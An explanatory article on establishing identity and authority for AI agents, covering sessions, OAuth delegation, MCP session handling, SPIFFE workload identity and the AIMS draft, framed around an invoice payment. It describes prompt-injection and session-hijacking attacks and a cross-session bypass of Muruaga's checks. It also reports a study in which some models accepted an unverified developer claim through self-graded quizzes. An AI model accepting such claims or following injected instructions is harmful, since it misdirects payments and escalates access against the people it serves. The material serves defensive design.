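# Establishing who is acting when an AI agent acts: sessions, workload identity, delegation tokens and short-lived capabilities

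## Who is acting when an AI agent acts

An AI agent is software that repeatedly calls a language model and uses tools to carry out a task. Some tools only fetch information. Others change a company's ledger or send instructions to a bank, so an agent with access to them can move money. Whoever runs the ledger or the bank's systems must decide whether to comply with each request, and to do that they need to know which agent sent it, on whose behalf, and with what permission.

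Identity and access management, the branch of computer security that deals with such questions, has for decades supplied passwords, certificates and access tokens for people and ordinary programs. Engineers are now adapting these tools for agents. Some of the specifications they use are finished standards, but many are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. Anyone may submit a draft, and drafts are not standards, though an IETF working group can adopt one and develop it further.

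### What "the agent" can refer to

The sentence "the AI paid the invoice" does not distinguish between the several things involved. The *model* is a trained network that takes in text and returns text. The *agent software* is the program around the model that holds the instructions and the list of tools, sends text to the model, reads the reply and runs whichever tool the reply specifies. A *workload* is one running piece of software, such as a single process or container on a particular machine, so a running agent is a workload. The *principal* is the person or organisation whose authority the action rests on. The *service* is the system that receives the request and either carries it out or rejects it.

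*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, makes similar distinctions and examines what evidence of identity exists at each level. For a model, the closest thing is a model card, in which the developer describes training data, intended use and test results, but no cryptography ties the card to the model actually running. An agent's identity lies in its configuration, meaning its instructions, its tools and the credentials its operator has given it, all of which can change. One configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once, and workload identity distinguishes these copies.

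The model's name is of little use to a bank trying to establish who is acting, because any number of firms can call the same model. Attackers usually don't need to alter the model either. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an attacker can steal the agent's credentials or insert instructions into its input (prompt injection) without changing the weights.

### Alice's invoice

Alice works in the accounts department of a company that owes a supplier 1,840 euros on a single invoice. She logs in to the company's accounting system and asks its invoice agent to pay the bill. The invoice agent compares the invoice with the purchase order, then passes the payment to a sub-agent, the payment agent, whose only job is to communicate with the bank. This transfer of a task and some authority is called a *handoff*. The payment agent sends a request to the bank's application programming interface (API),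 the entry point through which other programs send it instructions.

Alice is the principal for this payment. Her right to spend from the account comes from her employer, the bank's customer, which has told the bank which staff may pay what. If the invoice agent instead ran every night and paid whatever was due without anyone asking, her employer would be the principal.

The bank sees very little of this. It has no view of Alice's screen or of her exchange with the invoice agent. What reaches it is a message to move 1,840 euros from one account to another, plus whatever credentials came attached, a *credential* being any data that a party presents to prove its identity or its permission. From that, the interface must be able to answer:

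- Which running software sent this request, and what proves it?
- On whose authority does that software act?
- Did Alice in fact pass authority to it, and who vouches for that?
- Does the permission cover this payee, this amount and this invoice, or payments in general?
- Is the permission still in force, or has it expired, been withdrawn or already served its purpose?
- Through which agents did the authority travel on its way from Alice, and did any of them end up with more than the one before had to give?
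- If somebody disputes the payment in six months, what will show the answers to all of the above?

*Authentication* verifies that a party is who or what it claims to be. *Authorization* decides whether that party may perform a given operation on a given resource. A request can satisfy one without the other. The bank can be certain that it is talking to the company's payment agent and still refuse a payment because it exceeds Alice's limit of 1,000 euros. It can also receive a valid permission to pay the invoice from a sender it cannot identify, as happens when a thief copies the permission.

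The *acting subject* is the verified identity of the running agent and of the principal it acts for, if any. In the example, it is this run of the payment agent, acting for Alice. A language model can write "I am paying this on behalf of Alice" whether or not it is true, and text hidden in a supplier's invoice can induce it to, so the bank needs evidence that does not depend on what the model writes.

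### Signatures, tokens and the OAuth roles

Most of that evidence takes the form of digital signatures. A signer generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key *sk* secret and hands out the public key *pk*. The signer uses *sk* to compute a signature σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*) on a message *m*. Anyone with *pk* can then compute Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which accepts or rejects the signature. If somebody changes 1,840 to 8,140 in the message, verification fails, and without *sk* nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes. A valid signature therefore establishes that a holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the message is true or that the party presenting it is meant to have it.

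A signed token puts this to work. It is a short message in which a trusted service makes statements, called *claims*, about a party. The most common format is the JSON Web Token (JWT), which the IETF standardised in 2015 as RFC 7519. With the signature left off, a token for Alice might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "accounts-login",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "bank-payments",
  "exp": 1796122200
}
```

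The issuer (`iss`) is the service that made the token, and the bank uses it to choose the public key for checking the signature. The subject (`sub`) is the party the token is about. The audience (`aud`) is the intended recipient, so the bank rejects Alice's token for the travel-booking system. The expiry (`exp`) is given in seconds since the start of 1970, and this token stops working at 10:50 UTC on 1 December 2026. If the bank verifies the signature but skips the audience check, any other service that receives one of Alice's tokens could use it to spend her money.

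OAuth 2.0, the IETF's 2012 framework for giving software limited access to somebody's resources, assigns four roles. The *resource owner* can grant access, and here that is Alice, within the limits her employer has set. The *client* is the software that requests access, which is first the invoice agent and, after the handoff, the payment agent. The *authorization server* checks identity and policy and issues access tokens. The *resource server* hosts what the client is trying to reach, here the bank's payment interface, and accepts or refuses the tokens that clients present. The bank may run the authorization server itself or accept tokens from one that the company runs. OAuth was originally designed so that people could stop giving their passwords to applications that needed only one or two things from their accounts, and giving a password to an agent creates the same problem.

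### Impersonation and delegation

Suppose Alice does give the agent her banking password. The payment agent logs in with it, and the bank's log gains a line like this:

```
10:42:07 user=alice action=pay amount=1840.00 currency=EUR invoice=4471 result=allowed
```

This is *impersonation*: an agent acts with the principal's own credentials, so the service sees only the principal. The word implies no bad intent, since Alice may have agreed to all of it. In *delegation*, by contrast, an agent acts for a principal while both remain identifiable:

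```
10:42:07 for=alice actor=payment-agent/run-93 via=invoice-agent/run-58
         action=pay amount=1840.00 currency=EUR invoice=4471 result=allowed
```

Suppose the supplier reports a week later that no money has arrived. The payment went to an account the supplier has never heard of, and Alice insists that she did not enter that account number. An investigator working from the bank's log cannot tell what happened, because the first log line is consistent with at least four explanations. Alice may have typed the number herself, the agent may have misread the invoice, the invoice may have contained hidden instructions from an attacker, or somebody who stole the password may have used it with no agent involved.

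The second line rules out the first story and, if the bank properly authenticated the payment agent, the last one too. It also identifies two runs that the investigator can look up in the company's own records. The investigator can't use it to tell a misreading from an injected instruction, because both leave the same line at the bank.

Delegation also lets the bank stop the damage by withdrawing the agent's permission while leaving Alice able to work. Under impersonation, the bank can shut out the agent only by shutting out Alice too.

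The delegation line is evidence of who acted only if the actor's name comes from something the bank verified, such as a token that names both parties and is signed by the authorization server. If the payment agent fills in the `actor` field with a name of its choosing, the log doesn't establish who acted. RFC 8693, the IETF's 2020 standard for exchanging one token for another, draws the same distinction between impersonation and delegation and defines an `act` claim, in which the issuer names the actor.

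Many companies use neither arrangement and instead give their agents one shared *API key*, a long secret string that a program sends with each request. The bank's log would then show the accounting system as the payer, with no trace of Alice and no way to tell one run from another. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% treat agents as identity principals in their own right. If those figures are roughly correct, the delegation line above is still the exception.

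### What NIST objects to in current practice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes much of the digital identity guidance that American agencies and companies follow. Its *Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo dated 27 August 2026, reports that people commonly give agents both personal and work credentials, and says that "Credential sharing is a bad idea in all contexts." It argues that sharing undermines accountability, because a service is supposed to verify the identity and permissions of whoever attempts a transaction and cannot do so when the credential is shared. The harm is greatest where the parties need *non-repudiation*, meaning evidence strong enough that nobody can later credibly deny having acted. The post gives financial transactions and health information as examples.

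As a remedy, NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and entitlements, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. This is feasible today inside a company, which controls both the agent and the systems that register it. It is harder with consumers, because a shop or bank has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent. If the customer has shared a password, the business may be unable to tell the agent from the person. The post concedes that people will keep sharing credentials unless the secure option is also easy to use.

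Its other target is the agent that runs on an employee's own computer under that employee's account. Developers like this arrangement because it is convenient and they prefer to work locally. But the agent can then impersonate the user and has all of the user's access. If the invoice agent ran this way on Alice's laptop, it could open any file she can open, including files with stored keys, and it might find a browser window where she was already logged in to the bank. Even if the bank required a separate credential from every agent, it could still receive a payment order that looked like Alice's own. Local agents are also hard to register centrally. NIST expects them to persist anyway and recommends confining them with a hardened harness (the software around the model that limits what it can do) or a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container.

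Credentials can also leak through the conversation. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, includes a feature called elicitation, which lets software ask the user for more input during a task. That input can include a password, though NIST notes that the MCP specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive information. According to the NIST post, requiring a person to approve every request doesn't solve the problem either, because people who see too many prompts begin to approve them without reading them.

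Fisher and Galluzzo drew on public comments and on conversations with companies in the field. They give no counts, so the post is weak evidence of how widespread each practice is. The case against the practices hardly depends on how common they are, because someone reading a log that contains only Alice's name cannot tell whether Alice or her agent acted.

### NIST's project, and a dispute about foundations

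The comments in question were responses to a concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working demonstrations of security standards with commercial products. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, published the draft in February and took comments until 2 April. They propose a project with five areas of interest:

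- identifying agents, so that access systems can tell them from people;
- authorizing them, with OAuth 2.0 and policy-based access control;
- linking user identities to agents, so that delegation leaves somebody accountable;
- logging each agent's actions against that agent's identity;
- tracking where an agent's prompts and input data came from.

Much of the paper consists of questions, several of which the bank also faces. How does an agent prove its authority to perform a specific action? How can an organisation bind an agent's actions to a human authorization? Should an agent's identity be fixed, or last only as long as its task?

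Booth and colleagues deliberately keep their scope narrow. They include systems that take instructions, gather further context and may act on the result. They exclude language models used on their own and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and feeds them to a model. They concentrate on enterprise uses, such as office work, security operations and software development, and set aside external agents from untrusted sources for now. Their scope would therefore include Alice's company's half of the invoice payment, but not a bank dealing with a stranger's agent.

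The response came to over 600 formal submissions, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk on 10 November, which still described the demonstration project as planned. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), offers a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", where the concept paper wrote "AI"). On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalized more general guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. On 27 October, it followed its August post with a second in the same series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy (2026).

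Otsuka and colleagues reject the assumption, shared by all of this work, that existing standards are the right base to build on. They argue that identity infrastructure designed for humans cannot be extended to agents, because the two differ in kind. A human has legal standing and a persistent body that can be measured, whereas an agent is a configuration that its operator can copy or edit, has no legal personhood, and can behave differently when given the same input.

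The last of these points seems to prove less than they want. Authentication has never predicted how humans will behave either. A bank can be certain it is dealing with Alice without knowing whether she will pay the right supplier. Some existing standards were also designed for software from the start. One is SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to workloads. Their own review of the standards rates it as available now, though only for identity.

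Their objection is stronger where authority passes through several agents. They find that OAuth 2.0 handles a single step of delegation well but has no adequate way to express a chain. In the example, existing standards cover the step from Alice to the invoice agent well but offer less for the step from the invoice agent to the payment agent. NIST does not really dispute this. Its post points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one attempt to carry authorization through such a chain and narrow it along the way. The two sides disagree about whether extensions can close the gap.

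### From Alice to the audit record

For the 1,840 euros, a complete answer to the bank's questions would have seven links:

```
principal → session → workload → delegation → capability → action → record
```

Alice is the principal. Her login opens a *session*, a period of interaction that the accounting system's server ties to that login and uses to identify her. The payment agent runs as a workload with its own cryptographic identity. Ideally, that identity requires the agent to prove it holds a key, so that a copied token can't be used elsewhere. A *delegation token*, a signed statement that one party may act for another within stated limits, connects Alice to the agent. After any approval the company requires, a *capability* is issued under that delegation. A capability is an unforgeable token that both names a resource and permits stated operations on it. Here it would permit one payment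 of 1,840 euros to this supplier, for this invoice, within the next few minutes. The action is the request itself, which a *policy enforcement point*, a component outside the model, allows or blocks. The record links the outcome to each of these earlier steps.

An auditor follows the chain in reverse, from a line on the bank statement to the capability that permitted the payment, the delegation behind it, the run that used it and the session in which Alice made her request. If the company gave its agents a shared key, the auditor can trace the payment only as far as the accounting system. The records do identify Alice if she gave her agent her password, but they don't show whether she or the agent made the payment.

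## Authenticated sessions: taking identity from the login and not from the conversation

Alice's name enters the chain when she logs in. When a model composes a tool call on her behalf an hour later, the software around the model should take her identity from what the server stored at login, regardless of what anyone has typed since.

### From login to tool call

Many company logins use OpenID Connect, a login layer that the OpenID Foundation published in 2014 on top of OAuth 2.0. It adds an *ID token*, a signed statement of who logged in, when and how. For Alice, the process runs as follows:

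1. She opens the accounting system, which finds no session for her browser. It redirects the browser to the company's login service, along with a fresh random value called a nonce.
2. She enters her password and touches a security key, and the login service checks both.
3. The login service sends the browser back with a one-time code. The accounting system exchanges the code for an ID token over its own connection to the login service.
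4. The accounting system verifies the token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry. It also checks that the token contains the nonce, so that nobody can replay an old token.
5. It writes a row in its session table under a long random identifier and gives the browser a cookie holding only that identifier.

The ID token might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "accounts-login",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "accounting-system",
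  "nonce": "n-8Qf2xT",
  "auth_time": 1796115900,
  "acr": "aal2",
  "exp": 1796116200
}
```

The issuer never reassigns a subject (`sub`) to another person, which makes it a safer key than an email address that a new employee may inherit. The authentication time (`auth_time`) is when Alice logged in, here 09:05 UTC. The assurance level (`acr`, "authentication context class reference") describes the strength of the login. OpenID Connect lets the parties agree on the values, and `aal2` here stands for the second of NIST's three levels, which requires two different factors. A service can set policy on both the login time and the assurance level. The payment at 10:42:07 came 5,827 seconds (about 97 minutes) after the login, so if the company requires a login within the 15 minutes before any payment, the accounting system sends Alice back to step 2.

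When Alice types her request, the browser sends the text together with the cookie. The server looks up the row, starts the invoice agent and records which session the run belongs to, in a place outside the text that the model receives. The model eventually returns a tool call:

```
pay_invoice(invoice="4471", amount="1840.00")
```

The tool has no parameter for the user. The agent software supplies the subject:

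```
session = sessions.lookup(run.session_id)    # row written at login
subject = session.sub                        # "alice"
policy.check(subject, session.acr, session.auth_time, tool_call)
```

If the model adds `user="finance-director"`, the software rejects the call as malformed. If the supplier's invoice contains a hidden line attributed to the finance director, the model may act on it, but the row still contains `alice`. An attacker can still get the model to change the amount or the payee, because those values come from the model. The policy check then applies Alice's limits to the altered payment.

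### Models that test their own users

Without such a lookup, the model has to judge for itself who is typing. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, tested what happens when a user asks a model to do this. They told each of five models that the user was one of its developers, and all five declined to accept the bare claim. The researchers then asked each model for ten questions that would separate an original developer from an ordinary user, followed by a verdict of Verified, Not Verified or Cannot Verify. They prepared answers from public documentation and general engineering knowledge, without using the model under test. They never supplied an account, a signed assertion or a key.

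Claude refused to run the test because it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT wrote questions but returned Cannot Verify, on the grounds that the answers could show only knowledge. Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote questions, graded the answers and returned Verified, and Qwen then greeted the user with "Welcome back". Llama 3.2, given a longer version of the procedure, also accepted the user as its developer.

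Abbas and Xu call such a test a *model-issued pseudo-credential*. The same model writes the questions, decides what counts as a good answer and grades the answers, so the test uses no outside evidence. Harder questions wouldn't help, because a correct answer shows only that the user has some information, not who the user is. The information could have come from a leak or from another model.

The verdicts did not appear to relax any permissions. When asked what the new status changed, Qwen and Mistral both answered that it gave the user no additional access. Llama reported seeing its own runtime settings, some of which conflicted with the machine it was running on, but it still refused requests for host names and API keys. Abbas and Xu conclude that false authentication and privilege escalation are distinct failures.

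The evidence that permissions stayed unchanged is weak. For Qwen and Mistral, it consists of the models' own answers in chat interfaces where the researchers saw no tool execution. The paper also reports one outcome per model and no count of repeated trials, so the three-to-two split is a poor estimate of how often any of these models would accept a false claim to be a developer. Still, a single acceptance is enough reason for the designer of a payment system to check identity outside the conversation.

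### How a summary can promote a claim

From these results Abbas and Xu derive an invariant, a condition that must hold at every step. For any update that derives only from user or model text,

```
TrustedIdentity(t+1) = TrustedIdentity(t)
```

Trusted identity changes only when an external authenticator supplies a validated assertion. Agent software can easily break this rule by accident because it routinely turns conversation into stored state.

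Suppose Ben, a colleague of Alice's, tells the invoice agent that he is one of its developers and passes a quiz of the model's own making. At this point the verdict is only a sentence in a chat. By the afternoon the conversation has outgrown the amount of text the model can take in, so the agent software asks the model for a summary. The model writes:

```
user: Ben, accounts
role: developer, verified
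task: fix the invoice export
```

The software saves this to memory and loads it the next morning at the top of a new conversation, beside the operator's real instructions. The saved text leaves out the quiz and the model's initial refusal. A later step treats the second line as fact and passes `role="developer"` to a tool that opens the raw payment logs. If the tool relies on that argument, Ben now has a developer's access without stealing a password or forging a token.

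Abbas and Xu did not observe this transfer, but they present it as how a false verdict would become dangerous. They propose storing a role as a record of four fields (value, issuer, assurance and expiry) and preventing generated text from creating or upgrading the issuer and assurance fields. In the accounting system, the payment-log tool would read Ben's role from his session row or from a staff directory indexed by his subject. The line in the summary could then stay, because no permission would depend on it.

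### Session hijacking

The session identifier can be the weak point. A browser cookie is a bearer token, so anyone who sends Alice's cookie gets Alice's row. Websites reduce the risk with unguessable identifiers, encrypted connections and cookies that scripts on the page cannot read. These protections are less effective when programs pass session identifiers to each other and write them to logs.

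Earlier versions of MCP had an identifier of this kind. When the client, the part of the agent software that implements the protocol, connected to a server offering tools, the server could return an identifier in a header named `Mcp-Session-Id`. The client then repeated it on each later request. The Model Context Protocol (2025) security guidance describes two ways to abuse it. In the simpler one, an attacker obtains or guesses the identifier that Alice's client received after authenticating, and calls the server with it. A server that checks nothing else carries out the call as if Alice had made it.

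The other attack needs several servers that share a message queue. The attacker sends an event to one server under Alice's identifier, and that server places it in the queue. A second server, which Alice's client is connected to, collects the event and delivers it as if it were part of her work. The attacker doesn't need to read any of Alice's data, and the planted text may now reach her model.

Attackers can sometimes guess a session identifier. According to PolicyLayer, a security vendor, the MCP implementation oatpp-mcp used the memory address of a session object as the session's identifier. Computers reuse freed memory, so an attacker who opened and closed sessions in a loop could predict which addresses the server would later assign to other clients. The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw in October 2025 and published a working attack.

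Random identifiers prevent guessing, but they can still leak. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the session manager in MCP's Python toolkit routed requests by identifier alone, without checking that the authenticated caller had opened the session. Any other authenticated user with a leaked identifier could therefore take over the session.

The 2025 guidance therefore states that servers "MUST NOT use sessions for authentication." A server that uses authorization has to verify the credentials sent with each request. The guidance also recommends *session binding*: the server stores session data under a key that combines the user's identity, taken from the verified token, with the session identifier. Alice's data is then stored under `alice:1868a90c`. If Ben sends her session identifier with his own token, the server looks for `ben:1868a90c` and finds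 nothing. Bright Security's *MCP Session ID as Authentication* adds that the server should destroy the session when the token expires or is revoked, or when the user logs out. Binding doesn't help if Ben also has Alice's bearer token. Proof of key possession addresses that problem.

### What MCP requires since July 2026

The version of MCP dated 28 July 2026 drops the session header and protocol-level sessions, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The main reason Alexander gave in the proposal that led to the removal, ahead of security, was that developers had never agreed on what a session was. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, most desktop programs one per launch, and web clients typically one per page load. Few servers depended on sessions. In an automated survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, 90.0% did not refer to the session identifier in their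 application code, and 0.5% had tied authentication data to it.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) now requires the client to send an access token with every HTTP request to a protected server. The server must check the token's audience, return an error if the token is invalid or expired, and never pass on tokens meant for anyone else. But authorization remains optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and local servers that communicate through standard input and output are supposed to take credentials from their environment instead. A server can therefore follow the protocol without having any evidence of who is calling. Each request should also include the client program's name, but the client supplies that name itself.

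Some tools still need to keep state between calls, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes recommend explicit handles for this. In the accounting system, a `create_batch` tool might return `batch_x7k2`, and the model would pass that string back as an ordinary argument whenever it adds an invoice to the batch. The handle will then appear in chat logs and in the prompts of sub-agents, where other people may see it.

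That exposure is tolerable if the handle only names the batch. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends the same compound key as before, with the user's identity taken from the verified token. A model error can then select the wrong one of Alice's batches, but the model can't open Ben's by writing out his handle. On a server without authentication, the handle is unavoidably a bearer token, and Alexander advises giving it at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime.

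### Logout, scheduled jobs and shared agents

Suppose the bank's interface is down at 10:42, the payment agent keeps retrying, and Alice logs out at 11:00. Whether the agent stops depends on the credentials it holds. Her access token expired at 10:50, so to continue, the agent needs a *refresh token*, which a client exchanges for new access tokens without involving the user. OpenID Connect has a permission called `offline_access` for requesting one. MCP clients may request this permission if the authorization server offers it, and the server decides whether to issue a refresh token.

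In back-channel logout, the login service notifies applications that a user has logged out. Under OpenID's specification, applications should then revoke refresh tokens issued without offline access and should normally keep those issued with it. So when the company decides whether to grant offline access, it also decides whether logout will stop the agent, possibly weeks before anyone logs out. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, notes that enterprise systems have used offline access for years and that agents may make it more common.

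Refreshing a token does not make the login more recent. If a refreshed ID token includes the authentication time (`auth_time`), OpenID Connect requires it to be the time of the original login, 09:05 in Alice's case. A company that requires a login within the last 15 minutes would hold the 11:20 retry until she logs in again. If the company ignores `auth_time`, payments could go through in her name for as long as the refresh token lasts.

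The nightly run that pays whatever is due has no session because nobody logs in to start it. It can instead obtain a token in its own name through OAuth's client credentials grant. The job then acts for the employer, and it needs a workload identity to prove which program it is. If a developer ran the job with Alice's stored refresh token, the log would attribute the overnight payments to her, and the job would probably fail when she left the company.

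A shared agent has the opposite problem of too many logins. Say Alice and Ben both write to one invoice agent in a team channel, and Alice's message prompted the agent to open its connection to the accounting system. If the software attaches her token to everything on that connection, Ben can request a payment and the system will record it as hers. Draft text for the Model Context Protocol tells servers not to treat an open connection or a running process as a stand-in for a conversation. The agent software should likewise tie each message to its sender's session and use that sender's token for the resulting tool calls.

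Even so, the lookup can't settle every case, such as when Alice writes "prepare invoice 4471" and Ben replies "looks fine, send it". One workable rule makes whoever gave the final instruction the subject, so the payment falls under Ben's limits and the record lists Alice as having prepared it. Another option is for the software to prompt one of them to confirm in a separate window. If the model decides whose request it was, identity again comes from the conversation.

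### Where work continues and why it is permitted

A login record also can't show whether the payment that the agent is retrying is still wanted. Suppose Alice learned at 10:55 that the supplier had sent a corrected invoice, and withdrew her request before logging out. Her identity is still established and the refresh token still works, but there is no longer a reason to make the payment.

The essay *Sessions Are Not Missions* builds a general argument on cases like this. It uses "session" to mean the saved state that lets an agent resume after a crash or a closed laptop (its files, queued steps and cached credentials), rather than a login session. That state determines where the agent can continue working, but its permission to continue depends on what the essay calls the *mission*, which is the approved purpose with a record of who approved it, what it covers and what ends it. In one example,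 an agent is reconciling a vendor's invoices when the company suspends the procurement programme because the vendor is under legal review. The agent keeps posting entries to the ledger because its saved state is intact.

People rarely ran into this problem, because walking away from the computer both stopped the work and withdrew the intention behind it, but agents are built to keep going. According to the essay, saved runtime state is a worse place to keep authority than a token. A token expires, which forces the client to go back to the issuer, whereas engineers design saved state to survive interruptions. Sub-agents add to the problem if they receive the parent's cached credentials merely because the parent started them, since they then have no credentials of their own that could be revoked separately.

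The essay proposes a new component, a Mission Authority Service, to record the status of each approved purpose. The agent software would check it before resuming, starting a sub-agent or taking any irreversible step, and would halt high-risk work if the service did not respond. Agents would sometimes stop when they were still entitled to continue. The essay defends this tradeoff on the grounds that people notice a stalled agent and can adjust the rules, while an agent that keeps working after its approval ends leaves logs that look normal.

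The distinction is more convincing than the case for a new service. The essay's examples are hypothetical, and it includes no measurements. Somebody must still tell the service that the vendor is under legal review, and a company that forgets will get the same unwanted ledger entries as before. A company could also put the programme's status into the policy that its existing enforcement point checks on each request. The essay's objection is that every check would then have to reconstruct the purpose from scattered facts. That seems a real problem for a three-week project with several sub-agents, but a small one for a single invoice.

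### A signed envelope for the session

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) records part of the task's purpose in the session. When a task begins, infrastructure outside the model creates a signed *authorization envelope*. It contains the permitted resources, action types and data classes, forbidden combinations of actions, budgets, and a statement of the task's intent. The enforcement system also keeps a history of the agents' actions during the session. Each handoff can only narrow the envelope.

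The history is there because permissions that are harmless one at a time can be harmful together. An agent that may read confidential documents and may send external email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. If the envelope forbids that pair, then once the agent has read a confidential document, the policy enforcement point blocks external email for the rest of the session. Before every action, the system makes six checks, and a single failure is enough to deny the request:

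1. The acting agent has a verifiable identity in the chain that starts with the user.
2. The action is within scope, completes no forbidden combination and exceeds no budget.
3. The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy.
4. If the action scores high on irreversibility, reach and data sensitivity, it comes with a single-use approval for exactly these parameters.
5. The audit store is available to record the action.
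6. The action fits the intent declared at the start.

To test the checks separately from the model's own resistance to prompt injection, Muruaga assumed that the attack on the model had already succeeded. The main experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks in office work, banking, travel and Slack, and inserted the benchmark's attack call after the agent's first legitimate tool call. Over 609 pairs of task and attack, the success rate for leaking data fell to zero in all four domains, from between 75% and 100% depending on the domain. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as altering a scheduled payment. The authorization check took 0.24 milliseconds at the 99th percentile on an otherwise idle laptop processor.

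The protection also blocked legitimate work. Across 949 pairs, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human could grant approval. Under the strict setting, completion fell most in banking, from 68.8% to 50.0%.

The results also depend heavily on the quality of the list of forbidden combinations. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the complete list stopped all 544 data-stealing attacks. After Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of them succeeded. Even the complete list failed to stop 60.4% of the benchmark's 510 direct-harm attacks, which often used a single permitted action. Alice's misdirected payment is similar to these attacks because paying is allowed and only the account number is wrong. The envelope would stop it if the permitted resources named the supplier's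 account, or if the payment scored high enough to need approval and the approver noticed the wrong number.

Muruaga also wrote attacks with full knowledge of the design, and the checks blocked 23 of 24 variants. The one that succeeded read the data in one session and sent it out in another. This worked because each new envelope starts with an empty history. Session length is therefore a security setting. If a company opened a new envelope for every tool call, as ChatGPT did with MCP sessions, the rule against combinations would have no earlier actions to check.

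## Workload identity and proof of key possession

The nightly payment run starts without a user login, so it needs another way to prove which program it is. Many companies store an API key or password in a configuration file for the program to send, but anyone else who can read the file can then act as the program. Encrypting the file doesn't remove the problem, because the decryption key must also be stored somewhere. Workload identity systems avoid the stored secret by identifying a running program from what the cloud provider and the operating system can already observe about it.

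### How SPIRE identifies a process

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of specifications for workload identity. A SPIFFE ID is an address-like name such as `spiffe://company.example/accounts/payment-agent`. Here, `company.example` is the *trust domain*, a set of systems whose identities one authority vouches for. SPIRE is software that implements the specifications, with a central server and a helper program on every machine. Its documentation calls the helper an "agent", but it is unrelated to AI agents.

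An administrator first describes the payment agent to the server in a registration entry. The entry pairs a SPIFFE ID with *selectors*, the properties that a process must have to receive it:

```
SPIFFE ID:  spiffe://company.example/accounts/payment-agent
Parent ID:  spiffe://company.example/nodes/accounts-cluster
Selectors:  k8s:ns:accounts
            k8s:sa:payment-agent
```

These selectors refer to Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises containers. A process matches if Kubernetes runs it in the namespace `accounts` under the service account `payment-agent`. The parent ID limits the entry to certain machines. On a machine rented from Amazon, the process in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* goes roughly like this:

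1. The helper starts and obtains a document from Amazon that identifies the machine. It sends the document to the SPIRE server, which asks Amazon whether it is valid. This step is *node attestation*.
2. The server issues the helper a certificate of its own and sends it the registration entries for that machine.
3. For each entry, the helper generates a key pair, has the server sign a certificate for it, and caches the result.
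4. The payment agent starts and asks for its identity over a local socket, the Workload API. It sends no password, token or name.
5. The helper asks the operating system's kernel which process is calling, then asks Kubernetes about that process. This step is *workload attestation*.
6. The helper compares the answers with the selectors. If they match, it returns the certificate and the private key, and otherwise it refuses.

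The certificate is one form of SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (*SVID*). It contains exactly one SPIFFE ID, and other services verify it with the trust domain's public keys. The helper sends a replacement with a new key before the certificate expires. Each update lists every identity the process may currently use, and under SPIFFE, workloads should stop using any identity missing from the latest update.

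The payment agent now has a key that nobody had to write into a file. The SPIRE server's signing key is still a long-lived secret, and whoever steals it can issue any identity in the trust domain. Security also depends on Amazon, the kernel and the administrator's choice of selectors. With the entry above, anyone able to start a container in that namespace under that service account gets the payment agent's identity, whatever code the container runs. An administrator can be stricter by selecting on the digest (a hash of the contents) of the container image or on the hash of the program file, both of which are mentioned in a guide from the certificate vendor Evertrust.

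SPIFFE also assumes that a malicious workload cannot steal another workload's credentials after the helper has issued them. The operator has to decide how to achieve that isolation, which is the main difficulty on a laptop.

### Agents as workloads: the AIMS draft

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies these mechanisms to AI agents. Kasselman and colleagues work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. They describe an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a conceptual model built from SPIFFE, OAuth and the work of WIMSE, the IETF group on workload identity in multi-system environments. Version 03 of the draft is dated 6 July 2026. WIMSE has since adopted the draft, which continues as `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`.

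The draft treats every agent as a workload. Under version 03, each agent must have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE ID, and a credential that cryptographically ties the identifier to the agent. The credential must have an expiry time and should be short-lived. The draft calls static API keys an "antipattern" because they work for anyone who holds them, don't convey identity, usually last a long time and are hard to replace.

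It also forbids giving the language model access to the agent's credentials or its tools' credentials. Otherwise an injected instruction could make the model disclose them. Keeping credentials out of the prompt isn't enough if the model can run shell commands. A command that runs inside the payment agent's container has the same namespace and service account as the agent, so under the entry above it could call the Workload API and receive the private key. The operator would have to run such commands in a separate sandbox that can't reach the API's socket.

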